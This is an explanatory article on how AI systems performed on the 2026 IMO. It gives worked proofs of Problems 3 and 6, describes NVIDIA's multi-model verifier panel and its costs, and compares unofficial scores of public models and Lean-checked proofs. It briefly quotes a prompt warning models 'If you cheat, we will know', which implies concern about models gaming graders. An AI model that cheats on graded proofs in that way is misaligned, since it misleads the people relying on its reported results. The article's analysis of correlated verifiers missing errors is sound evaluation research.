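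For Xiang's half, the model uses the pigeonhole principle and matching cuts, as Chen does, with one change. Among the pairs of sets whose totals are close enough, it chooses one with the fewest segments. This ensures that the part of S beyond the end of T lies within a single segment. If an entire segment of S lay beyond the end of T, that segment and the empty set would be a close enough pair with fewer segments. Xiang therefore never has to halve leftover segments of S, which makes the cuts easier to count.

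The model seems to have had more trouble writing up Xiang's half. Its description of the matching cuts is the most laboured passage in the proof. It writes that the lengths along the two rows are "not positions on the original stick", and explains how to move each cut from an imaginary row back to the real segment. One sentence begins by saying to "Retain" an earlier claim, which makes sense in a note about revising a draft but not in a finished proof. These details look like repairs made in response to criticism. Such criticism would have been fair, because the segments in S may be scattered along the stick, and a proof that treats them as one continuous stretch has a gap.

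Criticism was generally important to the system's results. Leang and colleagues report that K2-Horizon-7B needed an average of 5.7 rounds of mathematical correction on the six IMO problems. When they instead let it make 8 to 16 independent attempts at each problem, without feedback on earlier failures, the system verified a solution to only one.

The proof contains no small cases. Like many finished proofs, it doesn't explain where its key idea came from, and it introduces Liu's marks at the start of his half without saying why they use powers of 2. The model may still have worked out n = 1 and n = 2 beforehand. RedNote's system may have computed examples, because it could run Python. A short program could find the best whole-number divisions of sticks of length 7 and 15 almost at once. It could also test a proposed cutting rule for Xiang on thousands of random divisions. This would be more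 valuable, because a single failure would save the system from trying to prove something false.

But a model can solve the problem without running any code. In Cline's test, AI graders gave both GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model Kimi K3 7 points for Problem 3, and their only tool was one for submitting the solution. Moshkov and colleagues report that NVIDIA's system, which had no tools, got only 1 point from the official markers.

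## Problem 6: an integer sequence that must repeat its pattern

Hung-Hsun Hans Yu of Taiwan wrote Problem 6. A contestant can usually see the sequence's pattern after computing a few dozen terms. Proving that the pattern continues forever is harder, and almost all of the difficulty is in one step about large prime factors.

### The rule and the simplest cases

The sequence starts with any integer a₁ greater than 1. Each new term is the next integer that shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. The task is to prove that there are positive integers T and L such that each term is followed T places later by one that is L larger.

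Many first terms give a simple sequence. If a₁ is even, the terms are all the even numbers from a₁ up. An odd number x > a₁ cannot be a term, because the even number x − 1 is already in the sequence and consecutive integers have no common factor. So T = 1 and L = 2. If a₁ is a prime p or a power of p, every later term must be a multiple of p, and every multiple qualifies, so T = 1 and L = p.

The smallest first term that fits neither case is 15, which Chen uses as an example.

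### The sequence from 15

The numbers 16 and 17 share no prime factor with 15, but 18 shares 3 with it, so 18 is the next term. 19 shares no prime factor with 15 or 18, while 20 shares 5 with 15 and 2 with 18, so 20 is also a term. 21 shares 3 with both 15 and 18 but no prime factor with 20, so it is not a term. Continuing this way gives the terms below.

| Terms | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
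| 1st to 8th | 15 | 18 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 40 | 42 |
| 9th to 16th | 45 | 48 | 50 | 54 | 60 | 66 | 70 | 72 |
| 17th to 24th | 75 | 78 | 80 | 84 | 90 | 96 | 100 | 102 |

Each number is 30 more than the one above it, which suggests T = 8 and L = 30. To prove this, it is enough to show that the terms are exactly the integers from 15 up that are divisible by 6, 10 or 15, that is, by at least two of the primes 2, 3 and 5.

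The first three terms are 15 = 3 × 5, 18 = 2 × 3² and 20 = 2² × 5. Every later term must share a prime factor with each of them, so it must be divisible by at least two of 2, 3 and 5. A term not divisible by 2 must be divisible by 3 (because of 18) and 5 (because of 20). One not divisible by 3 must be divisible by 5 (because of 15) and 2 (because of 18), and one not divisible by 5 must be divisible by 3 (because of 15) and 2 (because of 20).

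Conversely, any two numbers that are each divisible by at least two of these three primes must share one of them. Each such number therefore shares a factor with every earlier term and belongs to the sequence. Adding 30 to a number does not change whether 2, 3 or 5 divides it, so the pattern repeats forever. There are eight terms from 15 to 44, so T = 8.

This argument is complete only for sequences that start at 15, because it depends on three early terms that rule out every other possibility. The general proof has to show that something similar happens for every first term.

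### Redundant terms

Chen's version of the proof starts with a test for membership. An integer x that is at least a₁ is a term exactly when it shares a factor greater than 1 with every term smaller than x. Every term passes this test by the definition of the sequence. If x is not a term, it lies between two neighbouring terms. The larger of these is the first integer after the smaller one that passes the test against all earlier terms, so x must share no factor greater than 1 with at least one term below it.

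The test needs the condition x ≥ a₁. Chen's notes state the test for every x ≥ 1, which looks like a slip. For example, 6 shares a factor with every term of the sequence that starts at 15, but it is too small to be a term.

Many of the comparisons in this test are unnecessary. In the sequence from 15, the term 42 = 2 × 3 × 7 comes after 18 = 2 × 3². Any number that shares a factor with 18 is divisible by 2 or 3, so it also shares a factor with 42 and doesn't need to be tested against it.

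A term is redundant if every prime factor of some earlier term divides it. That earlier term may itself be redundant, but tracing back this way must end at a non-redundant term, because only finitely many terms come earlier. The membership test therefore needs only the non-redundant terms. In the sequence starting from 15, these are 15, 18 and 20.

### Why large primes make a term redundant

New primes never stop appearing in the sequence from 15. The term 42 brings in 7, 66 brings in 11, 78 brings in 13, and so on. If infinitely many of them affected later terms, the sequence might never settle into a pattern. The main claim of the proof rules this out:

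If a prime larger than a₁² divides a term, then that term is redundant.

We call such a prime large. The proof is by induction. It goes through the terms in order and, for each one, assumes that the claim is true of all earlier terms. The first term has no large prime factor, so there is nothing to prove for it.

A later term aₙ with a large prime factor p can be written as aₙ = p × c. We want to drop p and find an earlier term whose prime factors all divide c.

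The candidate c cannot be a term if it is smaller than a₁, so we may have to enlarge it without introducing a new prime factor. Let q be a prime that divides both a₁ and aₙ, which exists because the two terms share a factor. Since q is at most a₁, it is not p, so it must divide c. Multiplying c by q therefore introduces no new prime. Let b be the smallest of the numbers c, cq, cq², … that is at least a₁.

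Two things remain to check.

First, b must be smaller than aₙ. If c was at least a₁, then b = c, which is smaller than p × c. Otherwise, the number just before the last multiplication was less than a₁, so b is less than q × a₁. Since q × a₁ is at most a₁², which is less than p, and p is at most aₙ, b is smaller than aₙ in this case too.

Second, b must be a term. By the membership test, it is one if it shares a factor with every non-redundant term below it. Let d be such a term. Since d comes before aₙ, it shares some prime r with aₙ. By the induction assumption, no non-redundant term before aₙ has a large prime factor, so r is not p. But r divides p × c, so it divides c, and therefore b. So b and d share the factor r, and b passes the test.

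So b is an earlier term, and all its primes divide aₙ. That makes aₙ redundant, which completes the induction.

In the sequence starting from 15, for example, a₁² = 225, and 227 is a large prime. The term 1362 equals 227 × 6, so c = 6, which is less than 15. The prime 3 divides both 15 and 1362, so q = 3 and b = 18. Any earlier non-redundant term shares a prime with 1362, and since that prime isn't 227, it must be 2 or 3, both of which divide 18. So 18 is a term, and it makes 1362 redundant.

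Chen remarks that the limit a₁² can be lowered to a₁. This takes a better estimate of aₙ. Because c is a multiple of q, it is at least q, so aₙ is at least p × q. If p is larger than a₁, then p × q is more than q × a₁, which is more than b. The rest of the proof does not change. The limit can't be any lower in general, because when a₁ is prime, it divides every term.

### From finitely many primes to a repeating pattern

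The non-redundant terms contain only primes up to a₁², of which there are finitely many. Let L be the product of all these primes.

An integer x ≥ a₁ is a term exactly when it shares a factor with every non-redundant term. This includes terms larger than x, which add no new restriction because any two terms share a factor. Whether x is a term therefore depends only on which primes up to a₁² divide it. Each of these primes divides L, so the same ones divide x and x + L. Therefore, x is a term exactly when x + L is.

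Let T be the number of terms from a₁ up to, but not including, a₁ + L. Adding L to every term gives all the terms from a₁ + L up, in the same order. Since a₁ + L is T places after a₁, adding L to any term gives the term T places later, as the problem requires.

The L in this proof can be far larger than necessary. For a₁ = 15, L is the product of the 48 primes up to 225, which has 87 digits. Using the smaller limit of 15 leaves only the primes from 2 to 13, which gives L = 30,030 and T = 8,008. The example showed that L = 30 and T = 8 are enough. The size of L does not affect the mark, because the problem requires only a proof that some T and L exist.

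### What computing the terms can and cannot do

A short program can find the pattern for many first terms in seconds. The table lists some results, which arguments like the one for 15 confirm.

| First term | Later terms are the multiples of | T | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6, 10 or 15 | 8 | 30 |
| 21 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 35 | 10, 15, 35 or 42 | 34 | 210 |
| 77 | 14, 22 or 77 | 18 | 154 |

Such experiments suggest that membership depends on divisibility by a few primes, and that those primes are never larger than the first term. They might also lead a solver to look for redundant terms, since most terms have no effect on later ones.

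But the first terms can also suggest a false pattern. The sequence that starts at 77 continues 84, 88, 98, 110, 112, 126. The first 17 terms after 77 are all even, but the 18th is 231 = 3 × 7 × 11.

A longer computation would reveal that mistake, but it could not settle the problem, because it would cover only finitely many terms of each sequence and later terms keep bringing in new primes. Without the main claim, the millionth term might have a prime factor that excludes numbers the old pattern would allow. The statement also covers infinitely many first terms, so even a complete proof for each first term up to a million would leave almost all cases unproved.

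### Why the order of the integers matters

Since only the prime factors of each term matter, one could try to ignore the integers and work with sets of primes. Chen reports that some of the coordinators who marked the contest tried to prove such a version.

Two sets meet if they share at least one prime. Suppose a family of finite sets of primes contains a finite set of primes exactly when that set meets every set in the family. A set in the family is minimal if no smaller set in the family lies inside it. The coordinators' statement was that every such family has only finitely many minimal sets.

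For the sequence starting from 15, the family consists of all finite sets containing at least two of the primes 2, 3 and 5. Its minimal sets are {2, 3}, {2, 5} and {3, 5}. The general statement is false, though if it were true, Problem 6 would follow without any discussion of size. Chen does not give a counterexample, but the following construction produces one.

Colour the prime 2 red and 3 blue. At each stage, take the next two unused primes, p and q, and form two sets:

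- A contains all the red primes so far, and p.
- B contains all the blue primes so far, and both p and q.

Then colour p blue and q red, and go on to the next stage.

| Stage | p and q | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 7 | {2, 5} | {3, 5, 7} |
| 2 | 11 and 13 | {2, 7, 11} | {3, 5, 11, 13} |
| 3 | 17 and 19 | {2, 7, 13, 17} | {3, 5, 11, 17, 19} |

Every set in the table has at least one red prime and one blue prime. Each later A contains all the earlier red primes, and each later B contains all the earlier blue primes, so both intersect every earlier set. The A and B of the same stage share only p.

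To build a family of the required kind, we start with all the sets that the stages produce. We then go through all finite sets of primes in some order and add each one that meets every set already in the family. The resulting family contains a finite set of primes exactly when that set meets every set in the family.

Suppose this family had only finitely many minimal sets. Together they would contain only finitely many primes, so some stage would have a p that is in none of them. The A and B of that stage each contain a minimal set, and these two minimal sets must share a prime. But the only prime that A and B share is p, which is in no minimal set. This is a contradiction, so there are infinitely many minimal sets.

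This does not happen with the integers because they come in order of size. In the counterexample, the set {2, 7} is left out of the family because it shares no element with {3, 5, 11, 13}. The smallest integer divisible by all four primes in the second set is 3 × 5 × 11 × 13 = 2145. In a sequence that starts at 14 or below, 14 is considered long before 2145, so 2145 cannot exclude it.

The proof of the main claim uses size in the same way. It removes a large prime from aₙ to obtain a smaller number b, which is therefore considered before aₙ. If the integers came in a different order, b could come after aₙ, and some number in between might already have excluded it. A solution that never compares the sizes of two numbers must therefore have a gap.

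### Successful AI proofs

Neither Celia's proof of Problem 6 nor dots-note-3.0's appears to be public, but some publicly available models have also solved the problem. In Cline's test, AI graders gave 7 points each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and between 0 and 4 to the other six models. Kimi K3, which had received 7 on Problem 3, got 3. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with stricter marking, in which a proof earned 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step was missing. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems under this standard. A different AI model checked each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the checks.

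Leang and colleagues include a full proof by K2-Horizon-7B, the small model whose solutions to Problems 2, 3 and 5 appeared earlier. The proof also shows that only finitely many primes matter, but it controls the large primes differently from Chen's proof.

In the model's proof, an integer is good if it shares a factor greater than 1 with every term of the sequence. The good numbers from a₁ up are exactly the terms, but smaller numbers can be good too. A good number is a core if none of its smaller divisors is good. For the sequence starting at 15, the cores are 6, 10 and 15, the same three numbers used to describe all the terms. Chen's proof uses only certain terms, whereas the model's proof uses the cores, which can be too small to be terms.

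The proof first shows that any two good numbers share a factor. Numbers below a₁ need an argument because the definition compares a good number only with terms of the sequence. The model raises one of the two numbers to the power a₁ + 1. The result has the same prime factors and is larger than a₁, so it is a term, and the other good number must share a factor with it. Chen's proof also makes a number large enough without changing its set of prime factors, but does so by multiplying by q.

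The main step is to show that every prime factor of a core is below a limit B that depends only on a₁. This is easy if the core is itself prime, because it must then divide a₁. Otherwise, write the core as d = p × e, where p is prime. Then e is not good, because d has no smaller good divisor. There are two cases.

If e is larger than a₁, the membership test gives a term smaller than e that has no common factor with e. That term has a core divisor, c. Both c and d are good, so they share a prime. This prime cannot divide e, so it must be p. The proof is by induction on the size of the core, and c is smaller than d, so we can assume that all prime factors of c, including p, are below B.

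If e is at most a₁, the model applies the same argument to e raised to the power a₁ + 1, which is large enough for the membership test. It again finds a core c that p divides. This time c is smaller than a power that is below B, so p is also below B.

In the sequence starting from 15, with d = 10, p = 5 and e = 2, the relevant power is 2¹⁶ = 65,536, which is not good because it has no common factor with 15. The number 15 is itself a core and is divisible by 5, as the argument implies.

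Every good number has a core divisor that shares a prime factor below B with every term. Adding a multiple of all the primes below B to a good number therefore gives another good number. The model's proof sets L = B!, the product of the integers from 1 to B, and finishes much as Chen's does.

The proof is correct, and its induction is arguably neater than Chen's because it never has to construct a replacement for the term with the large prime. However, it uses much larger numbers than it needs. The model sets B = a₁^(a₁ + 1) + a₁ + 2. For a₁ = 15, this is about 6.6 × 10¹⁸, and L has more than 10²⁰ digits. When e ≤ a₁, the smallest power of e above a₁ would have been enough. That power is at most a₁², so using it would have lowered the limit on the primes to the one in Chen's main claim.

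## An official AI entry that failed on Problems 3 and 6

NVIDIA's system scored 30, losing six points each on Problems 3 and 6. The company has published its models, method, computing costs and all six proofs, so these failures are easier to study than Huawei's and RedNote's successes.

### Three versions of one model

The system uses Nemotron 3 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model. NVIDIA's public page for one of the contest versions, *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*, lists 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion active for each token. The model has about twice as many total parameters as RedNote's dots3-note Preview and more than three times as many active parameters. NVIDIA recommends running it on at least eight large graphics processors.

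The entry used three versions of the model together. One was the general model, which NVIDIA had already released. The other two were that model with extra training in mathematics.

- The SFT model had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Moshkov and colleagues gave it 414,890 examples based on about 15,800 hard problems. More than half show how to judge a proof, and about 68,000 show how to repair one.
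- The RL model had reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its more successful kinds of attempt more likely. The 9,597 training problems were ones that the general model solved in one, two or three out of four tries. A problem that it always or never solved would have given the training little to compare.

### How the search works

In the first round, each of the three models writes 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, for 384 attempts per problem. One prompt is a plain request for a proof. Others recommend a method, such as looking for an invariant, comparing at least three routes, or looking for a counterexample to the model's own construction. The prompts also tell the model to admit any gap it can't fill, and the plain one adds the warning "If you cheat, we will know". The prompts differ so that the attempts don't all repeat the same bad idea.

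The RL and SFT models then each judge every proof eight times, without access to an official solution. Each verdict consists of a written critique and a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal error. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 scores are 1.

If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs from all rounds so far and attaches up to eight critiques to each. Each of the three models writes four revisions of each proof, for up to 192 new attempts, which the same panel judges. The search lasts at most eight rounds. A full search would therefore produce 1,728 proofs of one problem and 27,648 verdicts on them.

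Once one of a model's proofs passes, that model stops writing, while the others continue to the end of the round. This produces up to three finalists. Each of the three models then marks every finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale from 0 to 7, and the system submits the proof with the highest average across its 48 scores. If finalists tie, it submits the shorter proof.

If the panel never accepts a proof, the highest-ranked proof becomes the only finalist, and the 48 scores don't affect what the system submits. The searches for Problems 3 and 6 both ran until the deadline, so this seems to have happened on both problems.

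The system did all this in ordinary language, with no formal prover, other tools or internet access.

### Results and computing costs

The table shows the costs that Moshkov and colleagues report for the contest. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

| Problem | Points | Round of submitted proof | Tokens to that proof | Tokens in total | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
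| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.6 million | 218 million | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 318 million | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 641 million | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20 million | 231 million | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36 million | 253 million | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 650 million | 1,246 |
| All | 30 | | 707 million | 2.31 billion | about 4,800 |

The total is equivalent to about 530 processors running throughout both exam sessions. The system did much of this work after it had found the proof it would submit. On Problem 1, it generated 39 times as many tokens as it needed to find its proof, because it finished the round in progress.

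The four successful proofs had passed the final selection within 76 minutes of the start of their session, and the two unsuccessful ones within 100 minutes. The system then spent the rest of each session on the unsolved problem. It generated about 870 million more tokens on Problems 3 and 6, over a third of the contest total, without producing a proof that it ranked higher. Its submission for Problem 3 was a first-round draft, and the panel ranked no later revision above it.

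### What the failed proofs probably lacked

Moshkov and colleagues do not explain where the two failed proofs go wrong, but a score of one point rules out a good deal.

NVIDIA's proof for Problem 3 probably established neither of the two bounds. It received one point, whereas proving one bound seems to have been worth about 4, judging by the United States team's scores. The one point may have been for the formula or for some smaller observation.

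The proof may have relied on one of the step-by-step cutting rules for Xiang that work only in small cases. Those rules fail so narrowly on the five-segment counterexample that a verifier unable to run a program would be unlikely to find it. This would explain why models scored the proof too highly, but it is only a guess about the mistake.

NVIDIA's answer to Problem 6 almost certainly lacked a sound proof that large primes don't affect membership. Little remains to be done after that step, so a sound proof of it would have earned far more than one point.

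### Two points too many

During the contest, the system kept a running estimate of its score. For each problem, it took the highest average verdict any of its proofs had received and multiplied it by 7, then added up the results. At the deadline, the estimate was about 32, two points above the official score.

Moshkov and colleagues later had a jury of three models from other companies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, mark the leading proofs. The jury's total was also about 32 points. Both estimates differed from the official score only on Problems 3 and 6, where they gave roughly four points in total and the official markers gave two.

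The jury was designed to be strict. It uses the lowest of the three models' scores, and if the scores differ by more than two points, each model marks the proof again after reading the others' assessments. Even the harshest model was therefore more generous than the IMO's markers. Because the panel and the jury made the same mistake, Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot.

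That may be right, but two points on two problems is weak evidence. The jury didn't have the IMO's marking schemes, so it may have found the same gaps as the official markers but given more partial credit. The system's own estimate is even cruder because it averages scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, which doesn't really give a mark out of 7.

The estimate of four points out of a possible 14 is also low. Neither the panel nor the jury mistook these proofs for complete solutions, and the panel was right to continue the search. The system's larger failure on Problems 3 and 6 was not finding a correct proof, or at least not recognising one and ranking it first.

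### When all sixteen verdicts are wrong

Problems outside the contest give stronger evidence of a blind spot. To see why it matters, suppose that each verdict on a correct proof has a 95 percent chance of being 1, independently of the others. The chance that all 16 are 1 is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44 percent, so the panel would reject more than half of all correct proofs. A flawed proof with a 50 percent chance of getting a 1 on each verdict would pass only once in 65,536 attempts, so the rule seems very safe.

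The calculation depends on the verdicts being independent. If the models all share a misunderstanding that hides a particular error, the sixteenth verdict is no more likely to reveal it than the first.

Moshkov and colleagues tested the panel on 300 proofs for 30 practice problems, treating the jury's marks as correct. The published percentages imply that 123 proofs received full marks and 177 did not. The table gives the results for several possible rules as numbers of proofs.

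| Verdicts of 1 needed | Correct proofs accepted, of 123 | Incorrect proofs accepted, of 177 |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 from the general model | 95 | 56 |
| All 8 from the RL model | 44 | 22 |
| All 8 from the SFT model | 38 | 8 |
| All 16 from RL and SFT (the contest rule) | 23 | 2 |
| 14 of those 16 | 50 | 30 |
| 12 of those 16 | 85 | 45 |

The sample deliberately contained many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these rates would not hold for an ordinary batch. But they show why NVIDIA chose such a strict rule. Allowing two dissenting verdicts would have accepted 27 more correct proofs and 28 more incorrect ones. Wrongly accepting a proof ends the search, whereas a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool, where the models can revise it or the system can still submit it.

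One of the two incorrect proofs that passed had only a small formal slip, and the jury gave it 6. The other got 0. It wrongly assumed that reordering the columns of a table would not affect the problem, and an explicit counterexample disproves its answer. Yet all 16 verdicts on it were 1, as were eight more from the general model.

郑佳美's commentary for the Chinese technology outlet 雷锋网, *英伟达开源 IMO 金牌配方* (2026), attributes this to the models' common origin. All three derive from Nemotron 3 Ultra and share much of its knowledge and many of its tendencies, so extra votes strengthen the consensus without making the proof more credible. The article suggests adding verifiers built on different models, a program that searches for counterexamples, algebra software, and formal provers for parts of an argument.

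The jury from other companies caught the error in the case of the columns, which supports using different models. But it also graded Problems 3 and 6 too generously, so mixing models may not be enough. A counterexample search looks more promising for this kind of mistake. It could have shown that a cutting rule in Problem 3 was false without any understanding of the proof. It would have been less useful for Problem 6, where the statement is true and a flawed proof may not contain any claim that an example can refute.

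### Nearly four more hours on Problem 6

Moshkov and colleagues left the system running after the deadline. In the eighth round, after 8 hours and 25 minutes of searching, it found a new proof of Problem 6 that it ranked above its submission. By then it had used 610 million more tokens and 890 more GPU-hours than at the deadline. The panel did not accept the new proof.

A group of mathematicians then marked the proof unofficially, without the official marking scheme, and gave it 4 points out of 7. Those points would have brought the system's total to 33. The panel was again right that the proof was incomplete. The extra time had clearly led to progress on this problem, but not on Problem 3.

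An unlimited deadline would therefore have helped NVIDIA somewhat, but there is no sign that it would have raised the score to 42. Without comparable figures for RedNote's and Huawei's systems, we cannot tell how much of their lead came from better models, better checking or more computing.

### What helped

NVIDIA tested the parts of its system on the 30 practice problems. Twenty came from a new collection of 200 unpublished problems created with the olympiad author Titu Andreescu, and ten came from recent competitions. The jury of models marked the proofs out of a combined 210 points.

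Revision greatly increased the number of accepted proofs. The RL model alone had accepted proofs for 7 of the 30 problems after one round and 23 after eight. The SFT model started with 10 but finished with 21. All three models together reached 23 after two rounds. Their final score was 188, against 180 for the RL model alone, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the combined system used more computing.

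A more careful test compared two ways of spending the same amount of computing in the first round, with these scores on the 30 problems:

- 128 attempts by the RL model scored 135.
- 256 attempts by the RL model scored 139.
- 128 attempts by the RL model and 64 by the SFT model scored 159.

The last two options used almost the same number of tokens. Doubling the RL model's attempts gained 4 points, while adding the SFT model gained 24, because the SFT model could solve some problems that the RL model could not. Adding the general model didn't get any more problems accepted in the first round, but NVIDIA kept it because its drafts gave the later rounds more variety.

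The practice results may have made the system's unaccepted proofs look better than they were. Five problems still had no accepted proof after eight rounds, and the jury gave the top-ranked proofs of those five an average of 4.2 points. In Shanghai, the official markers gave the system's two unaccepted proofs one point each. Two proofs are too few to show much, and the contest problems may have been harder, but the jury's generosity with partial solutions could explain some of the difference.

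### What did not help

Moshkov and colleagues also tried several more elaborate methods. In one, the system collected lessons from all the failed attempts at a problem and gave them to the models as they revised. This sped up progress at first, but after ten rounds of revision the system had solved 42 of 51 hard problems, compared with 44 for the ordinary method. Presumably the shared lessons made the attempts more alike, though the researchers did not test this.

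In another, the models combined the best parts of four different proofs. Each method solved 22 of 47 problems, and 21 of those were the same.

Ranking proofs by how few scores of 0 they had, rather than by their average score, also tied with the ordinary method at 44 of 51. It had seemed promising because a single 0 often pointed to a real gap that was not apparent from the average.

The most informative failure was an attempt to save computing by giving each first draft only three quick verdicts and keeping only the best 32. For problems that the normal system had solved by revision, Moshkov and colleagues traced each accepted proof back to its first draft. In 44 percent of cases, the quick check would have discarded that draft. Human experts examined 14 of the proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct. The other was for a problem whose statement had left out some assumptions.

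## Public models and machine-checked proofs

Several models that anyone could rent or download in the summer of 2026 scored higher in unofficial tests than NVIDIA's system did in the contest, and one of them did so without a harness. The investor Deedy Das tested seven models and reported 42 points each for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. IMO markers did not grade any of these proofs. The scores depend on which graders each tester chose and how many attempts each model had.

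### Claude Opus 5 without a harness

Claude Opus 5 was the model with the least help. According to its system card, a technical document published with the model's release, Anthropic gave it no tools and asked for a rigorous, self-contained proof of each problem. Each answer, including the reasoning that led to it, could be at most 256,000 tokens long. The model wrote four independent solutions to every problem, 24 in all. One of them took a second attempt, with less reasoning, because the first hit the token limit.

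A model wrote a marking rubric for each problem, and Anthropic checked the rubrics against published solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then judged each proof separately, and a proof counted as correct only if all three agreed. All 24 proofs passed. Two of the three judges are Anthropic models, and NVIDIA's panel had shown that related models can miss the same error. But human experts also graded six of the proofs, one per problem, and gave each 7 points. Anthropic had picked these six in advance by their position in the set.

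Succeeding on all 24 attempts is good evidence that Anthropic's model solves these problems reliably, because a model with a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt would do so only about 8 percent of the time. The model also uses far fewer tokens than NVIDIA's system, which needed 707 million to produce the six proofs it submitted. Six answers of the maximum length would total about 1.5 million. The main weakness of the evidence is that Anthropic tested its own product and does not say who the experts were.

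### Eight models and what they cost

Cline wanted to find the cheapest way to reach the gold-medal cutoff. It gave the problem to each of the eight models it tested and asked for the model's strongest complete solution. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the anonymized proofs on the IMO's scale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The graders also had reference solutions, some in Lean.

Seven of the eight models got full marks on Problems 1, 4 and 5, so the table shows only the other three problems and the total.

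| Model | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 3 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 2 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

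Cline's headline result is that DeepSeek V4 Flash's run cost 12 cents, about 140 times less than Claude Fable 5's. DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active for each token, and is similar in size to RedNote's dots3-note Preview.

The claim that DeepSeek V4 Flash won gold is weaker. Only 21 of its 30 points are for complete proofs, and the other nine are partial credit from AI graders. On Problems 3 and 6, a jury of models had given NVIDIA's proofs about twice as many points as the official markers did. If Cline's graders were too generous by two points in total, DeepSeek's score would fall below the gold boundary of 29.

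Counting each model's best attempt also raises the scores, since an official entrant submits only one proof per problem. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent, chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. An official entrant can also make many attempts, but it then has to pick the right one without knowing the marks, which is where NVIDIA's system had trouble. The listed prices also leave out the discarded attempts. Cline repeated the runs partly because its own harness had bugs in the first round, which it fixed to avoid penalising models for them.

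GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score doesn't depend on partial credit, and other groups also report it. Kimi K3's results vary more. Cline gave it seven points fewer than Das did, possibly because the grading, the attempts or the instructions differed.

### How much a harness adds

The *AutoFyn Technical Report* compares the same models in different harnesses. AutoFyn works in rounds. In each one, a coordinating agent sends out other agents to explore, plan, write and review a proof, and saves the useful results to files. The next round starts a new conversation with only those files, so the model isn't distracted by hours of earlier text.

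Between rounds, AutoFyn uses programs to try to refute the proof. For a bound, a program searches small and extreme cases for a counterexample. For an algebraic result, algebra software looks for a discrepancy. A counterexample shows that a step is wrong, but a step may still be wrong if the search finds none.

The baseline for each model was its own provider's coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex. The graders used the 7-or-0 standard described earlier, but they must occasionally have given marks in between, perhaps for small slips, because some totals are not multiples of 7. The scores for the three weaker models are averages over three runs.

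| Model | Provider's agent | AutoFyn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 |

All three weaker models scored below the gold boundary in their providers' agents and above it in AutoFyn. GLM 5.2 rose from a bronze-medal score of 20.7 points, close to the 21 it got from Cline, to a gold-medal score.

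None of the three models solved Problem 3 in any of the 18 runs. Without that problem, a model can normally get at most 35 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored less than a point below that in AutoFyn. GLM 5.2 must have solved Problems 2 and 6 in most of its runs, because Problems 1, 4 and 5 are worth only 21 points together. So the harness made a large difference on two of the hard problems, 2 and 6, but none on Problem 3.

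This qualifies the earlier suggestion that a counterexample search might have helped NVIDIA on Problem 3. Such a search can rule out a false cutting rule for Xiang, but it doesn't lead a model to the pigeonhole argument. The weaker models may have abandoned one bad rule after another without changing their approach, though the published totals don't show this. A companion study by Hasan, Dutta and Moon analyses where the proofs failed.

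The gains are also hard to credit to any one part of AutoFyn because, according to the report, the harnesses differed in running time, tools, access to outside information and number of agents. Access to outside information is a particular concern because solutions to the IMO problems were online the day after the second exam. The company that built AutoFyn also ran the test, so the medallists' review of the grading is important.

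### What Lean guarantees

AutoFyn's developers think refutation is enough for olympiad problems, but that research would need a proof assistant such as Lean. Several systems have used proof assistants on the IMO problems anyway.

A Lean file contains a formal statement and a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every one. If a case is missing or a step doesn't follow, the check fails. All of NVIDIA's verifiers accepted the practice proof with the wrong answer, but the kernel would have rejected it because valid steps can't lead to a false conclusion.

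Machine-checked proofs are longer than informal ones. In Problem 3, for example, Chen's notes treat it as clear that each player should take the longest piece left. A Lean proof has to define the pieces, the turns and a strategy, and then prove this fact from the definitions.

AxiomProver, a system of several agents made by the startup Axiom Math, wrote long machine-checked proofs for the Putnam, a contest for university students in North America. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens, and the proof has 652 lines. The third took 165 minutes, and its proof has 1,333 lines, including 78 smaller theorems. Axiom (2026) mentions another proof of 2,054 lines that took 518 minutes, nearly as long as both IMO sessions together. The company calls this "the tax you pay" for turning an obvious argument into a checked one.

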